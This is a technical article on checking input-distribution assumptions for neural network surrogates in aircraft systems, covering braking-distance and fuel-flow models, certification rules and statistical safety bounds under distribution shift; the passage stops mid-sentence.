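# Verifying input-distribution assumptions for learned components in safety-critical aircraft systems

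## Why a learned component's safety depends on its inputs

A learned component is a part of an aircraft system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming it by hand. Manufacturers are developing such components for tasks like finding a runway in a camera image or predicting aircraft performance. Much of the evidence that a learned component works comes from running it on examples. That evidence holds only for flights that resemble the examples, both in the conditions they contain and in how often each occurs. Verifying the component's input-distribution assumptions means checking that flights resemble the examples in these ways, before the aircraft enters service and for as long as it flies.

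When a jet approaches a short, wet runway, an onboard computer can predict how far it will roll before it stops, and the crew compare that distance with the runway they have. Manufacturers have detailed reference models for this calculation that authorities have already accepted, but these models usually need too much memory and computing time to run on the aircraft (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*). Airbus researchers therefore trained a small neural network to reproduce the reference model's answers. Engineers call this kind of fast stand-in a surrogate.

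A neural network surrogate that overestimates landing distance may send the crew to another airport unnecessarily, but one that underestimates it may cause the aircraft to run off the end of the runway. In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) therefore defined safety for this use as a high probability that the surrogate's estimate exceeds the reference model's.

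Now suppose that the network's training examples came mostly from dry runways, moderate aircraft masses and light winds, and that this landing involves slush, a nearly full load and a tailwind. At a given speed, a heavier aircraft carries more energy for the brakes to absorb. With a 10-knot tailwind, an aircraft flying at 130 knots through the air crosses the runway threshold at 140 knots over the ground. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the aircraft has about 16% more energy than it would in still air. Slush reduces the grip of the tyres. Because the network saw few examples of this combination, training has done little to constrain its output here. It still returns a distance, and an ordinary regression network attaches no warning to it.

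Crews have already had a version of this problem with landing computers that contained no neural network. In December 2005, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 ran off the end of a runway at Chicago Midway. According to *Boeing 737-700*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the reported wind gave a tailwind of eight knots, while company policy allowed less than five when braking was poor. The landing computer showed about 560 feet of runway to spare for fair braking and about 40 feet for poor braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that, for poor conditions, the computer based some of the displayed margins on a lower tailwind than the crew had entered, and did not show this on the screen. The board's *Aircraft Accident Report* lists the undisclosed assumptions among the contributing causes. For a landing at Burbank, California, the NTSB put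 the actual tailwind at 13 to 18 knots, while the calculation used 5. The aircraft also touched down 1,000 feet beyond the assumed point.

In conventional software, an investigator can find an assumption about inputs in a line of code or a table entry. In a neural network, the assumption consists of which training examples the engineers included and in what proportions, so it has no specific location in the network.

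Even a surrogate that copies its reference model perfectly can be wrong, because it also copies any errors in the data behind that model. Landing data for wet runways are an example. In 2019 the FAA warned operators that these data might not give a safe stopping margin in moderate or heavy rain. The US business-aviation association NBAA (2019) reported that tyre friction in the accidents and incidents behind the warning had been significantly lower than engineers expected from the airworthiness standards.

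### Data, sampling and distribution

Regulators are prepared to consider the simplest methods first. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a mainly French industrial working group, covers only offline supervised learning, in which every example pairs an input with the right answer and learning stops before the system enters service. To create an example for the braking network, an engineer picks an input (a combination of values such as mass, speed, wind and runway state), runs the reference model on it and records the resulting distance.

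Engineers divide the examples into separate sets, each with its own job:

- **Training data** fix the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The Airbus team used 544,000 training examples.
- **Calibration data** set a correction to the finished network. The Airbus correction adds a fixed amount to every predicted distance, because a network trained in the usual way falls short of the reference model about as often as it exceeds it. This set held 181,000 examples.
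- **Test data**, another 181,000 examples, measure how the corrected network performs on inputs that played no part in building it.

The separation matters because a network can match its training examples closely and still do worse on new ones. Likewise, if engineers choose the correction to remove every underestimate from a set of examples, finding zero underestimates on that set doesn't show that the correction will work on new examples.

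Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained model. Approximation error occurs when no setting of the weights can reproduce the target function exactly, and optimisation error occurs when the training procedure stops short of the best setting. Estimation error, the one that concerns input assumptions, arises because the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, and a different sample would have produced a different network.

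Test results are evidence about future landings only if the test inputs arise in the same way as future inputs will. The standard statistical assumption is that the samples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every input comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. Recorded flight data can easily violate independence. If engineers took 181,000 test inputs second by second from fifty landings, the inputs within each landing would share one aircraft, one runway and one spell of weather, so the set would contain closer to fifty samples' worth of information than 181,000. Inputs from a random-number generator avoid this problem, but the generator's settings then determine what a typical landing looks like, and they may not match landings at real airports.

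The input distribution is the description of how often each combination of input values occurs. It appears inside the Airbus definition of safety. Write *f* for the reference model, *g* for the surrogate and *P* for the input distribution. The surrogate is (1 − ε)-safe if, for an input *X* drawn at random from *P*,

Probability( *g*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*X*) ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The small number ε is the tolerated rate of underestimates. It has no meaning until *P* is specified, and Ducoffe notes that *P* is open to choice. Engineers can spread samples evenly over a range of conditions or draw them from real operations. With an even spread, the choice of range matters a good deal, because a wide range can fill the sample with easy cases that seldom occur.

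This is also why an input can be allowed but rare. An aircraft may be allowed to land with a tailwind of up to 10 knots but encounter a 9-knot tailwind only once in several hundred landings. How often each tailwind occurs depends on the airports, the seasons and the fleet, even though the permitted range is the same for every operator.

A surrogate's overall error rate can depend heavily on how often each runway condition occurs. Suppose it underestimates on 1% of wet-runway landings and 0.01% of dry ones. If 5% of the test data are wet, the overall rate is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.01%, or about 0.06%. If an airline then flies the aircraft to places where 40% of landings are wet, the rate rises to about 0.41%, nearly seven times as much, even though the network is unchanged. Statisticians call the difference between the two input distributions a distribution shift. Checking each input against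 its limits would not detect this shift, because every landing is still within the permitted range and only the mix has changed. By contrast, an out-of-distribution input, such as the slush landing above, is unlike anything in the data, so a check on that single input might catch it.

### How aircraft approval works

Before an aircraft system can be approved, engineers must first work out what would happen if each of its functions stopped or gave a misleading output, and assign each result to a severity class. For large aeroplanes, each class has a probability target, which limits how often the failure may occur. The class also determines a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous development must be.

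| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Probability target, per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
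| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less, for reference | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

How critical a braking-distance network is would depend on how its output is used. An output that the crew check against an independent calculation is less critical than one used to command the brakes directly.

The targets and the levels address different problems. A pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, so a probability target suits it. A software mistake is present from the first flight and shows up whenever the triggering inputs do, and testing alone cannot show that such mistakes are rare enough. Even if the test set of 181,000 independent landings produced no underestimates, it would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 181,000, or 1.7 in 100,000 landings, for landings drawn from the same distribution. Converting this to a rate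 per flight hour takes further assumptions about how the aircraft flies and how often an underestimate ends in harm. For design mistakes, authorities therefore rely on disciplined development, and the DAL sets the degree of discipline.

For conventional software, much of that discipline consists of tracing. Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have executed. If a requirement covers tailwinds above 10 knots, a reviewer can find the lines that handle them and check the coverage data to see whether any test has executed those lines.

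Neither technique works on learned weights. A neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, and each weight typically contributes to predictions across the whole range of conditions, so no group of weights corresponds to the tailwind requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two industry bodies now writing a standard for learned components, identifies this as a gap in present practice because a machine produces the low-level design and engineers cannot trace it directly to functional needs. Coverage works even less well. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, so a network could reach full coverage without ever being tested on a wet runway.

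Reviewers can examine the data instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has built its guidance around "learning assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the component performs well enough on new inputs. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explained that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. Coverage of operating conditions therefore replaces coverage of code, so someone must first write those conditions down.

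### Who sets the rules in late 2026

No authority has yet finished a general set of binding requirements for learned components in aircraft. In Europe, the main working document is Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024. It covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and includes objectives for defining a component's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its designers intend it for. EASA can refer to the paper in individual certification projects until formal rules exist, but describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

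The rules themselves are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the EU's AI Act and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. Comments on the first closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

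The industry standard is late as well. A joint committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE has been working on it, as ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, and only up to DAL C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, too, will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B. EASA also will not assign a learned component a lower level merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

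The US has taken the opposite approach. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025), the FAA works within its existing rules and settles new questions one application at a time, through an "issue paper" that records which evidence will count. Their example is similar to the braking network. Collins Aerospace replaced a heavy computation with a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and chose the function for its low criticality (DAL D). The company described the network's ODD, data, training and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how that evidence could meet the regulations.

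The FAA has reservations about the joint standard, which it thinks focuses too much on the development process and not enough on the finished component. It expects applicants to show measurable characteristics of the model they deploy, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and the completeness of its data, meaning that the data must cover the whole domain of valid inputs. The FAA classes any output for an input outside the ODD as unintended behaviour.

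## What a learned flight-performance model assumes

To state which inputs are valid for a learned component, engineers need to know what goes into it, what comes out and how they made its training examples. Every training example for the braking-distance surrogate is a calculation by the reference model, not a recorded landing.

### Inside the braking-distance surrogate

Ducoffe names speed as an input and notes that braking distance rises with it. A landing calculation also needs other inputs, which might include the aircraft's mass, the wind along the runway, the runway's slope and surface state, and the crew's chosen braking setting. Mass and wind can have any value within a range, while surface state and braking setting come from short lists. In *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*, Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) developed a check for networks that mix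 these two types of input and applied it to the braking-distance network. The check searches for places where a change for the worse, such as a higher speed, shortens the predicted distance. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) later presented the same analysis as possible evidence for certification.

The physics is simple in outline. An aircraft of mass *m* that starts braking at ground speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². If the average force slowing it is *F*, it stops after a distance

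*d* = *mv*² / (2*F*).

A 60-tonne aircraft that brakes from 140 knots with an average force of 120 kilonewtons needs about 1,300 metres to stop. The force is hard to determine because the brakes, air resistance, reverse thrust and slope all contribute to it, and most of these contributions change as the aircraft slows. A detailed model has to calculate those changes through the whole roll, while the surrogate estimates the stopping distance directly from the inputs.

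Calculation speed matters because the system may have to update its estimate during the approach. Ducoffe cites EUROCAE's 2017 standard for runway overrun alerting systems, which warn a crew that the aircraft may not stop on the runway. These systems have to repeat their estimates as speed and position change. Memory matters too. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) trained a network to imitate a heavy simulation code for aircraft with six inputs and one output. The network consists of 17,088 numbers, about 70 kilobytes at four bytes each. In flight, the aircraft compares the output with a threshold to decide whether to launch an action. With an overestimating surrogate, the aircraft launches the action less often, but only when it is safe.

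Engineers can also replace just part of a performance calculation with a learned model. *Neural Network Applications in Aircraft Performance Functions* (Attili, 2023) approximated only the aerodynamics and propulsion parts of a performance function, then measured how much errors in those parts affected the final answer.

### Six kinds of assumption

Engineers who rely on the braking-distance surrogate assume that each input stays within the range they sampled, that inputs occur in the combinations they sampled, and that each combination occurs about as often as it did in the data. They also assume that the reference model describes the real aircraft, that sensors and software deliver correct values to the network, and that the aircraft does not change.

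The easiest assumption to write down is the range of each input. If the engineers sampled tailwinds of up to 10 knots and an aircraft lands with 15, training did not constrain the network's output there, and the direction of the error can depend on the network's design. Ducoffe mentions the softsign function, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which is common in software written with SCADE, a development tool for safety-critical code. Its value stays between −1 and 1, so the output of a network made of softsign units levels off when the inputs go far outside the training range. Real braking distance keeps growing with the square of speed, so at high enough speeds such a network must underestimate it. According to Ducoffe, certification authorities require engineers to over-approximate the operational domain, which means sampling all of it and usually somewhat more.

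An input can lie within the training range of every variable and still resemble no training example. A heavier aircraft has to approach faster to produce enough lift. The required speed varies with the square root of mass, so an aircraft that approaches at 140 knots when it weighs 65 tonnes approaches at about 116 knots when it weighs 45. Recorded landings would therefore form a band that runs from light and slow to heavy and fast. If the flaps jam on a 45-tonne aircraft, the crew may have to land at 140 knots. A check on each range would accept both values, but the recorded data contain no landing that combines them.

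Engineers who generate their own inputs can fill this gap, but only sparsely. Gauffriau and colleagues placed 150,000 examples on a fixed grid, which allows only about seven values for each of the six inputs if every input has the same number of values. They drew another 150,000 examples uniformly from the whole domain.

Neither a grid nor a uniform sample reflects how often flights meet each condition. Suppose an airline's crews use the low braking setting for 90% of landings, and the airline then asks them to use the medium setting so that aircraft leave the runway sooner. The medium setting, which supplied at most a tenth of the examples, now accounts for most landings. This is the same kind of distribution shift as an airline's move to wetter airports.

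The fourth assumption is that the reference model is accurate, because the surrogate copies its errors. Suppose the reference model gives 1,500 metres for a wet runway and the surrogate gives 1,560, which is safe by the Airbus definition. If the real runway allows 20% less stopping force than the reference model uses, the aircraft needs 1,875 metres, 315 more than the surrogate told the crew. In 2019 the FAA warned about an error of this type in landing data for heavy rain.

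Developers of reference models also have little data for some conditions. BADA (Base of Aircraft Data) is a widely used set of performance equations from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation. According to *Modeling Tail-Specific Performance Using Historical Flight Data and Machine-Learning Techniques* (del Pozo Domínguez, 2020), an older version, BADA 3, is accurate only in normal operating conditions, where most of its reference data lay. BADA 3 also leaves out the effects of air compressibility, which matter at high speeds and altitudes.

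Inputs received in flight are a separate source of error. The braking network's training inputs are exact because the engineers chose them. In flight, the same quantities come from sensors, crew entries and software that converts units and rescales values. Suppose a programmer reverses the sign of the wind, so that a 10-knot tailwind reaches the network as a 10-knot headwind. An aircraft with an airspeed of 130 knots then touches down at a ground speed of 140 knots, but the network's estimate is for a landing at 120 knots. The aircraft has 36% more energy to lose than it would at 120 knots, even though every input was within its range.

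Even correct processing can differ between training and service. Because recorded flight data commonly contain outliers and noise, del Pozo Domínguez removed the outliers and smoothed the signals before fitting any model. The smoothing filter normally estimates each point from the points before and after it. This works on a finished recording, but an onboard computer has no later measurements to use. If engineers trained a network on signals smoothed this way and then gave it live signals, its input distribution would change even with every sensor working.

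The last assumption is that the aircraft stays the same. Suppose two aircraft land on the same wet runway with identical speed, mass, wind and braking setting, but one has worn tyres that grip less well. The network receives the same six inputs both times and returns the same distance, although the aircraft with worn tyres rolls further. No check on the inputs can distinguish these landings. The same problem arises with any unmeasured variable that affects stopping, such as rubber deposits on the runway. Engineers need other evidence to detect such changes, such as maintenance records or measured stopping distances.

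### Fuel flow for aircraft types outside the training data

Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization properties of deep learning for aircraft fuel flow*, measured how much accuracy a neural network loses when its inputs are unlike its training data. The network predicts fuel flow, the mass of fuel an aircraft burns per hour. Its inputs are the state of the flight, including altitude, speed and temperature, and a description of the aircraft and its engines, with entries such as wing span, maximum take-off mass, number of engines and rated thrust. Because the network uses this description instead of a type name, the researchers could apply it to aircraft types that were not in the training data.

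They trained the network on 64 aircraft types and held back 37 others, with 1,000 flights for each type. The flight paths came from the position and speed signals that aircraft broadcast, and the researchers added wind and temperature from weather data. The broadcasts do not include mass, so the researchers repeated each calculation for six take-off masses, from 70% to 95% of the maximum. They treated the fuel flow from a newer version of BADA, 4.2.1, as the right answer.

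To measure how much two types differ, the researchers converted each characteristic to a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects its rank among the aircraft types. They then combined the differences as an ordinary straight-line distance:

distance(*a*, *b*) = √ Σₖ ( *q*ₖ(*a*) − *q*ₖ(*b*) )²,

where *q*ₖ(*a*) is the scaled value of characteristic *k* for type *a*. On this measure the Airbus A318 and A319 are 0.11 apart, while the A320 and one version of the much larger A330 are 1.53 apart. For each of the 37 unseen types, the distance that matters is the one to its nearest neighbour among the 64 training types.

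The network's average error was 0.54% on new flights by the aircraft types it was trained on and 9.22% on unseen types, about 17 times as high. The table below groups the published results for the 37 unseen types by distance. The last column gives the results of a simpler method, in which an engineer scales BADA's fuel flow for the nearest known type to account for differences in take-off mass and number of engines.

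| Distance to nearest training type | Number of unseen types | Network: average error | Network: lowest to highest error | Scaled nearest type: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 10 | 4.5% | 1.4% to 14.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 8.3% | 3.0% to 14.6% | 14.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 11 | 11.9% | 6.1% to 18.9% | 26.0% |
| Above 0.6 | 6 | 13.8% | 6.4% to 21.4% | 20.1% |

An aircraft type's distance from its nearest neighbour predicts the average error fairly well, but not the error for a single type. The ATR 42-400, a small turboprop, was only 0.08 from its nearest neighbour and had an error of 14.6%. One version of the Fokker 100 was much farther away, at 0.64, but had an error of 6.4%. Jarry and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few turboprops and four-engined aircraft.

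The largest error, 21.4%, was for a version of the Airbus A340, a four-engined airliner smaller than a Boeing 747. The training set included 747s, which also have four engines, and twin-engined aircraft of about the A340's size, but no four-engined aircraft of that size. This is a real instance of the jammed-flap problem. The simpler method had a smaller error, about 14%, because it explicitly corrects for the number of engines.

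A range check would have flagged the A380, which is heavier than any of the training types, but the errors for its two versions were lower, at 15% and 17%. The distance measure also places the A380 (about 0.5) closer to the training data than that A340 (0.71). This may be partly because ranking the values discards how far an extreme value lies beyond the next one.

A dataset can have millions of examples and still cover some inputs sparsely. The fuel-flow network trained on millions of combinations of altitude, speed and temperature, but on only 64 distinct sets of aircraft characteristics, and it overfitted to those 64. The researchers reduced the overfitting by adding a little random noise to the characteristics during training. This cut the average error on 37 unseen aircraft types from 13.5% to 10.3%, although their type-by-type results for the same noise level average 9.2%. They compared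 several noise levels on those same 37 types and kept the best, so the error on other new types is probably somewhat higher.

The mix of flight phases also affected accuracy. Level flight fills the densest part of the data and is the easiest phase to predict, with errors of 0.2% to 0.35%, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% in descent. When the researchers resampled the training data to favour rarer conditions, errors fell in climb and descent but rose in level flight. Resampling would therefore benefit an airline with many short flights, which spend more of their time climbing and descending, more than a long-haul airline. On the unseen aircraft types, it raised the average error from 12.4% to 13.5%.

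All of these errors are differences from BADA's estimates. The researchers used BADA instead of measured fuel burn because they could not obtain recorded data for enough aircraft types. Their calculations assumed full thrust in every climb and idle thrust in every descent, and they removed points outside BADA's flight envelope, the set of speeds and altitudes it permits. The 0.54% error therefore means the network closely matches BADA in ordinary flight. Checking BADA's accuracy for a particular aircraft requires recorded flights.

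### Differences between individual aircraft

*Aircraft Fuel Flow Modelling with Ageing Effects* (Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues, 2025) compared BADA with data from quick access recorders, which log measurements such as speed, altitude and fuel flow. The data covered about 19,000 flights by nine Airbus A320-214s, aged 3 to 14 years. Over the test flights, BADA underestimated the fuel burned by 4.81%. The A320-214 was one of the 64 training types in the study of unseen aircraft, and the network reproduced BADA's figures for it with an average error of 0.51%. A surrogate can therefore match its reference model closely even when that model is less accurate for the real aircraft.

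Part of the gap arises because BADA describes new aircraft. As del Pozo Domínguez explains, engines and airframes deteriorate with use, maintenance changes their performance again, and airlines configure the same type differently. But ageing does not explain all of BADA's error. When Jarry and colleagues fitted an age correction to the recorded data, the estimated total came within 0.26% of the fuel burned, but the typical error at any moment fell only from about 100 to 85 kilograms per hour.

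They also trained a neural network on the recorded flights without giving it the aircraft's age, so it in effect learned the fleet's average age. It overestimated fuel flow by about 20 kilograms per hour for the younger aircraft and underestimated it by about 15 for the older ones. These errors largely cancelled, so its total for the test flights was only 0.22% too low. If the airline sold its younger aircraft, much of that cancellation would disappear, even though neither the network nor the remaining aircraft had changed.

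Adding age as an input removed most of this bias. For younger aircraft, the average error fell from 50 to 40 kilograms per hour. But beyond 15 years, where there were no recordings, the network's ageing correction rose and then fell, which would mean that old aircraft start to become more efficient with age. The researchers also tried multiplying the network's output by a correction of the form 1 + *a* log(age + 1), in which only *a* is learned. This correction keeps rising smoothly with age because the researchers built that behaviour into the formula.

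Age is also an imperfect substitute for an aircraft's condition. An engine wash or overhaul restores some of the aircraft's lost performance but does not lower its age. Two 12-year-old aircraft therefore have the same age input even if their engines are in quite different condition. The researchers had no maintenance records, and with only nine aircraft they could not cleanly separate the effect of age from other differences between aircraft.

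An alternative is to fit a separate model to each aircraft. del Pozo Domínguez did this in two ways with recorded data from Boeing's European research centre. One method adjusted BADA's coefficients to match a specific aircraft, and the other fitted a purely data-driven model. Both were more accurate than standard BADA. However, one aircraft's recorded flights are unlikely to cover the whole flight envelope. For the first method, del Pozo Domínguez filled the gaps with artificial performance data, so the fitted model depends again on the model that generated that data. A model fitted to one aircraft also goes out of date as that aircraft wears or receives maintenance, so engineers have to decide when to refit it.

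Test results can hide these differences if the same aircraft supply both the training and the test flights. In the ageing study, the researchers split each aircraft's flights by date, so all nine aircraft appeared in both sets. The results therefore do not show how well the network would predict for an aircraft it was not trained on. In *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling*, Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2025) split their data by aircraft, which is a stricter test. They also had recordings from nine A320-214s, all flown by the French airline Aigle Azur. They trained on five aircraft, used two to select the model and tested on the remaining two.

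The model predicts a whole flight path using ordinary differential equations (ODEs), which describe how fast quantities change. At each step, neural networks estimate fuel flow and how quickly speed and the angle of climb or descent are changing. The software combines these estimates with standard equations of motion, calculates the aircraft's state four seconds later and repeats. The model also receives the pilots' recorded selections, such as target altitude, target speed and flap setting.

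On 500 test flights, the learned model's average altitude error was 62 metres, compared with 167 metres for a simulation based on BADA. In descent, the errors were 182 and 560 metres respectively. The learned model's error in total fuel used was 1.5%, compared with 3.0% for the simulation. Jarry and colleagues caution against treating these results as a failure of BADA, because its developers built it to represent an aircraft type in general, not to reproduce individual flights. They had trained their own model on aircraft of the same type from the same airline.

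The researchers also warn that the model may behave unrealistically when pilots make unusual selections or when flights fall outside the training distribution, because it contains few physical limits. Each predicted altitude and speed also becomes an input to the next step, so a small early error can make later inputs unlike anything in the recordings, even on an ordinary flight. The researchers trained the model on four-minute sequences but tested it on complete flights, which averaged nearly two hours. Its low errors suggest that this drift stayed small on those flights. The two test aircraft were not in the training data, but they were the same type as the training aircraft and belonged to the same airline.

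## How a safety guarantee depends on the input distribution

Low errors on 500 test flights are not enough for a safety argument, which must also cover landings that were not sampled. For the braking-distance surrogate, the Airbus team's (1 − ε)-safety guarantee covers those landings by limiting the rate of underestimates to ε, but only for inputs drawn from the stated distribution *P*.

### From a count of errors to a bound

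Nobody can calculate the true probability of an underestimate, *p*, because that would mean running both models on every possible input. The team instead drew *n* inputs independently from *P*, ran both models on each and counted the underestimates. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* uses Bernstein-type inequalities to convert the observed proportion, written *p̂*, into an upper limit on *p*. In its standard form, Bernstein's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

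*p* ≤ *p̂* + √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) ln(1/δ) / *n* ) + ln(1/δ) / (3*n*).

The last two terms allow for chance in which inputs are sampled. If a network failed on one landing in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 landings would still contain no failure about 37% of the time. When failures are rare, *p*(1 − *p*) is small and so is the square root, which makes this inequality well suited to safety work. With 181,000 inputs, δ = 10⁻⁹ and no observed underestimates, it limits *p* to about 0.0003. Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but ignores how rare the failures are, gives about 0.0076.

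A δ of 10⁻⁹ means that about one data sample in a billion would be so unrepresentative that the stated limit on ε, the rate of underestimates in operation, was wrong. It is not a failure rate, although 10⁻⁹ is also the target for catastrophic failures. Reducing δ requires relatively few extra runs of the reference model because δ enters through a logarithm, so going from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples ln(1/δ), from 6.9 to 20.7. Reducing ε requires far more runs: even with no observed underestimates, showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ at a δ of 10⁻⁹ takes about 207 million.

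### Raising every prediction

Before correction, the surrogate failed too often for any bound to be useful. Ducoffe reports that a network trained in the usual way, by minimising mean squared error, underestimated on 55% of the test inputs. A second network, trained with a loss function that penalises underestimates more heavily, still underestimated on 53%. The team therefore raised every prediction by a fixed amount, *t*, equal to the largest underestimate among the 181,000 calibration inputs, which was the smallest correction that left none of them underestimated.

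The simple bound does not apply when *t* is chosen this way, because Bernstein's inequality requires engineers to fix the correction before they see the data. The team therefore proved a version that holds for all values of *t* at once, including whichever value the engineers pick afterwards. This is possible because a larger correction can only remove underestimates, so limits on *p* at a well-chosen set of values also limit it between those values.

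The corrected networks underestimated at most one input in 181,000 on the test set, a rate of no more than 10⁻⁵. The guaranteed bound is much higher, with ε at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻⁹. An airline with 1,000 landings a day could have an underestimate every two or three days without contradicting the guarantee.

A tighter figure is possible. Take a correction that engineers fix in advance, and suppose they then observe no underestimates. If the true rate were above ε, the probability of *n* clean draws would be below (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

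ε ≈ ln(1/δ) / *n* = 20.7 / 181,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

less than a third of the published figure. In fact the same result holds when *t* is the largest underestimate in the calibration set. The rate after correction can exceed ε only if all *n* calibration inputs missed the most severe cases, those that make up a share ε of *P*, and the probability of that is again at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The bound for all values of *t* is still useful, because engineers may prefer a smaller correction that leaves a few underestimates in the calibration set.

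The correction makes the surrogate less accurate. It raised the two networks' mean squared errors from 5.3 and 5.7 to 112 and 142. If a network's errors average zero, adding *t* to every prediction raises the mean squared error by *t*², so the correction must have been between 10 and 12 units, while the typical error beforehand was about 2.3. To limit the drop in accuracy, the team added a term to the loss function that estimates the later correction. This term discourages the rare, large underestimates that determine *t*. A network trained this way had a mean squared error of 94 after correction.

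### When service differs from the calibration data

Let *B* be the set of inputs on which the corrected surrogate underestimates. *B* stays the same when the aircraft enters service, because neither the network nor the reference model changes, but the proportion of landings that fall in *B* can change a great deal.

Write *Q* for the distribution of landings in service, and suppose that no input is more than *r* times as common under *Q* as under *P*. Then

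*Q*(*B*) ≤ *r* × *P*(*B*) ≤ *r*ε.

With *r* = 10, the Airbus limit rises from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻³, or one landing in 250.

Engineers may know only how far apart the two distributions are overall. A common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to any set of inputs. It adds directly to the limit:

*Q*(*B*) ≤ ε + total variation distance.

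A distance of 0.01 raises the limit from 0.0004 to 0.0104, 26 times the original. The bound has to allow for the extra 1% all falling in *B*, because the measure does not identify which landings changed.

The two bounds can give very different answers for the same change:

| Change in service | Largest ratio *r* | Limit from *r* | Total variation distance | Limit from distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
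| Wet landings rise from 5% to 40% | 8 | 0.0032 | 0.35 | 0.3504 |
| One landing in 1,000 is in conditions absent from *P* | Unlimited | None | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| No input is more than 10 times as common | 10 | 0.0040 | Up to 0.9 | Up to 0.9004 |
| Only the distance is known | Unknown | None | 0.01 | 0.0104 |

The first row assumes that wet landings keep the same mix of masses, speeds and winds. The ratio works well there because the change is large but confined to conditions the calibration data contained. In the second row, a few landings are in conditions the engineers never sampled, so the ratio is infinite. The distance stays small because so few landings are affected.

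Engineers can prepare for a change of this kind when they choose *P*. If half of the calibration inputs are wet, neither wet nor dry conditions can be more than twice as common in service as under *P*. The limit is then at most 8 × 10⁻⁴, whether an airline flies in a desert or a rainy region. Sampling every input evenly across its range can give a much weaker guarantee. If real landings occupy only half of the range of each of six inputs, they fill at most 1/64 of the sampled volume, so *r* is at least 64 and the limit is at least 0.026.

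If engineers know how common each condition will be in service, they can reweight the calibration data instead. For the airline that moves from 5% to 40% wet landings, each wet example would count eight times and each dry example 0.63 times. *High probability risk control under covariate shift* develops guarantees that use such weights. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same, as it does for a surrogate with a fixed reference model. In tests on synthetic fraud data and on images, the method was less conservative than discarding examples until the mix matched. But weighting reduces the useful amount of data. In the wet-runway case, 181,000 weighted examples would carry about as much information as 51,000 drawn from the new mix. Running the reference model on more wet inputs would avoid this loss.

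More general results need further assumptions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) bounds the extra error after a shift using properties of the model and a computable measure of the shift. The bound requires limits on the model's regularity and complexity, and the paper also describes cases where no certificate is possible.

### Building an allowance for shift into the margin

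Engineers can also enlarge the correction beforehand to allow for a shift of limited size. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) does this by extending conformal prediction, which sets an error margin by ranking the errors on calibration data. For the braking surrogate, engineers would rank the reference distance minus the predicted distance, which is positive for an underestimate.

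Ordinary conformal prediction sorts the *K* calibration errors in ascending order and sets the margin to the error at position (*K* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate the engineers tolerate. With 2,000 errors and a tolerated rate of 20%, this is the 1,601st error. A new error from the same distribution has at least an 80% probability of falling within the margin. This probability is averaged over both possible calibration sets and new inputs. The Airbus guarantee is stronger in this respect, because its limit on the failure rate holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

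The robust version allows for a total variation distance of up to *s* between calibration and service. The formula simplifies to position

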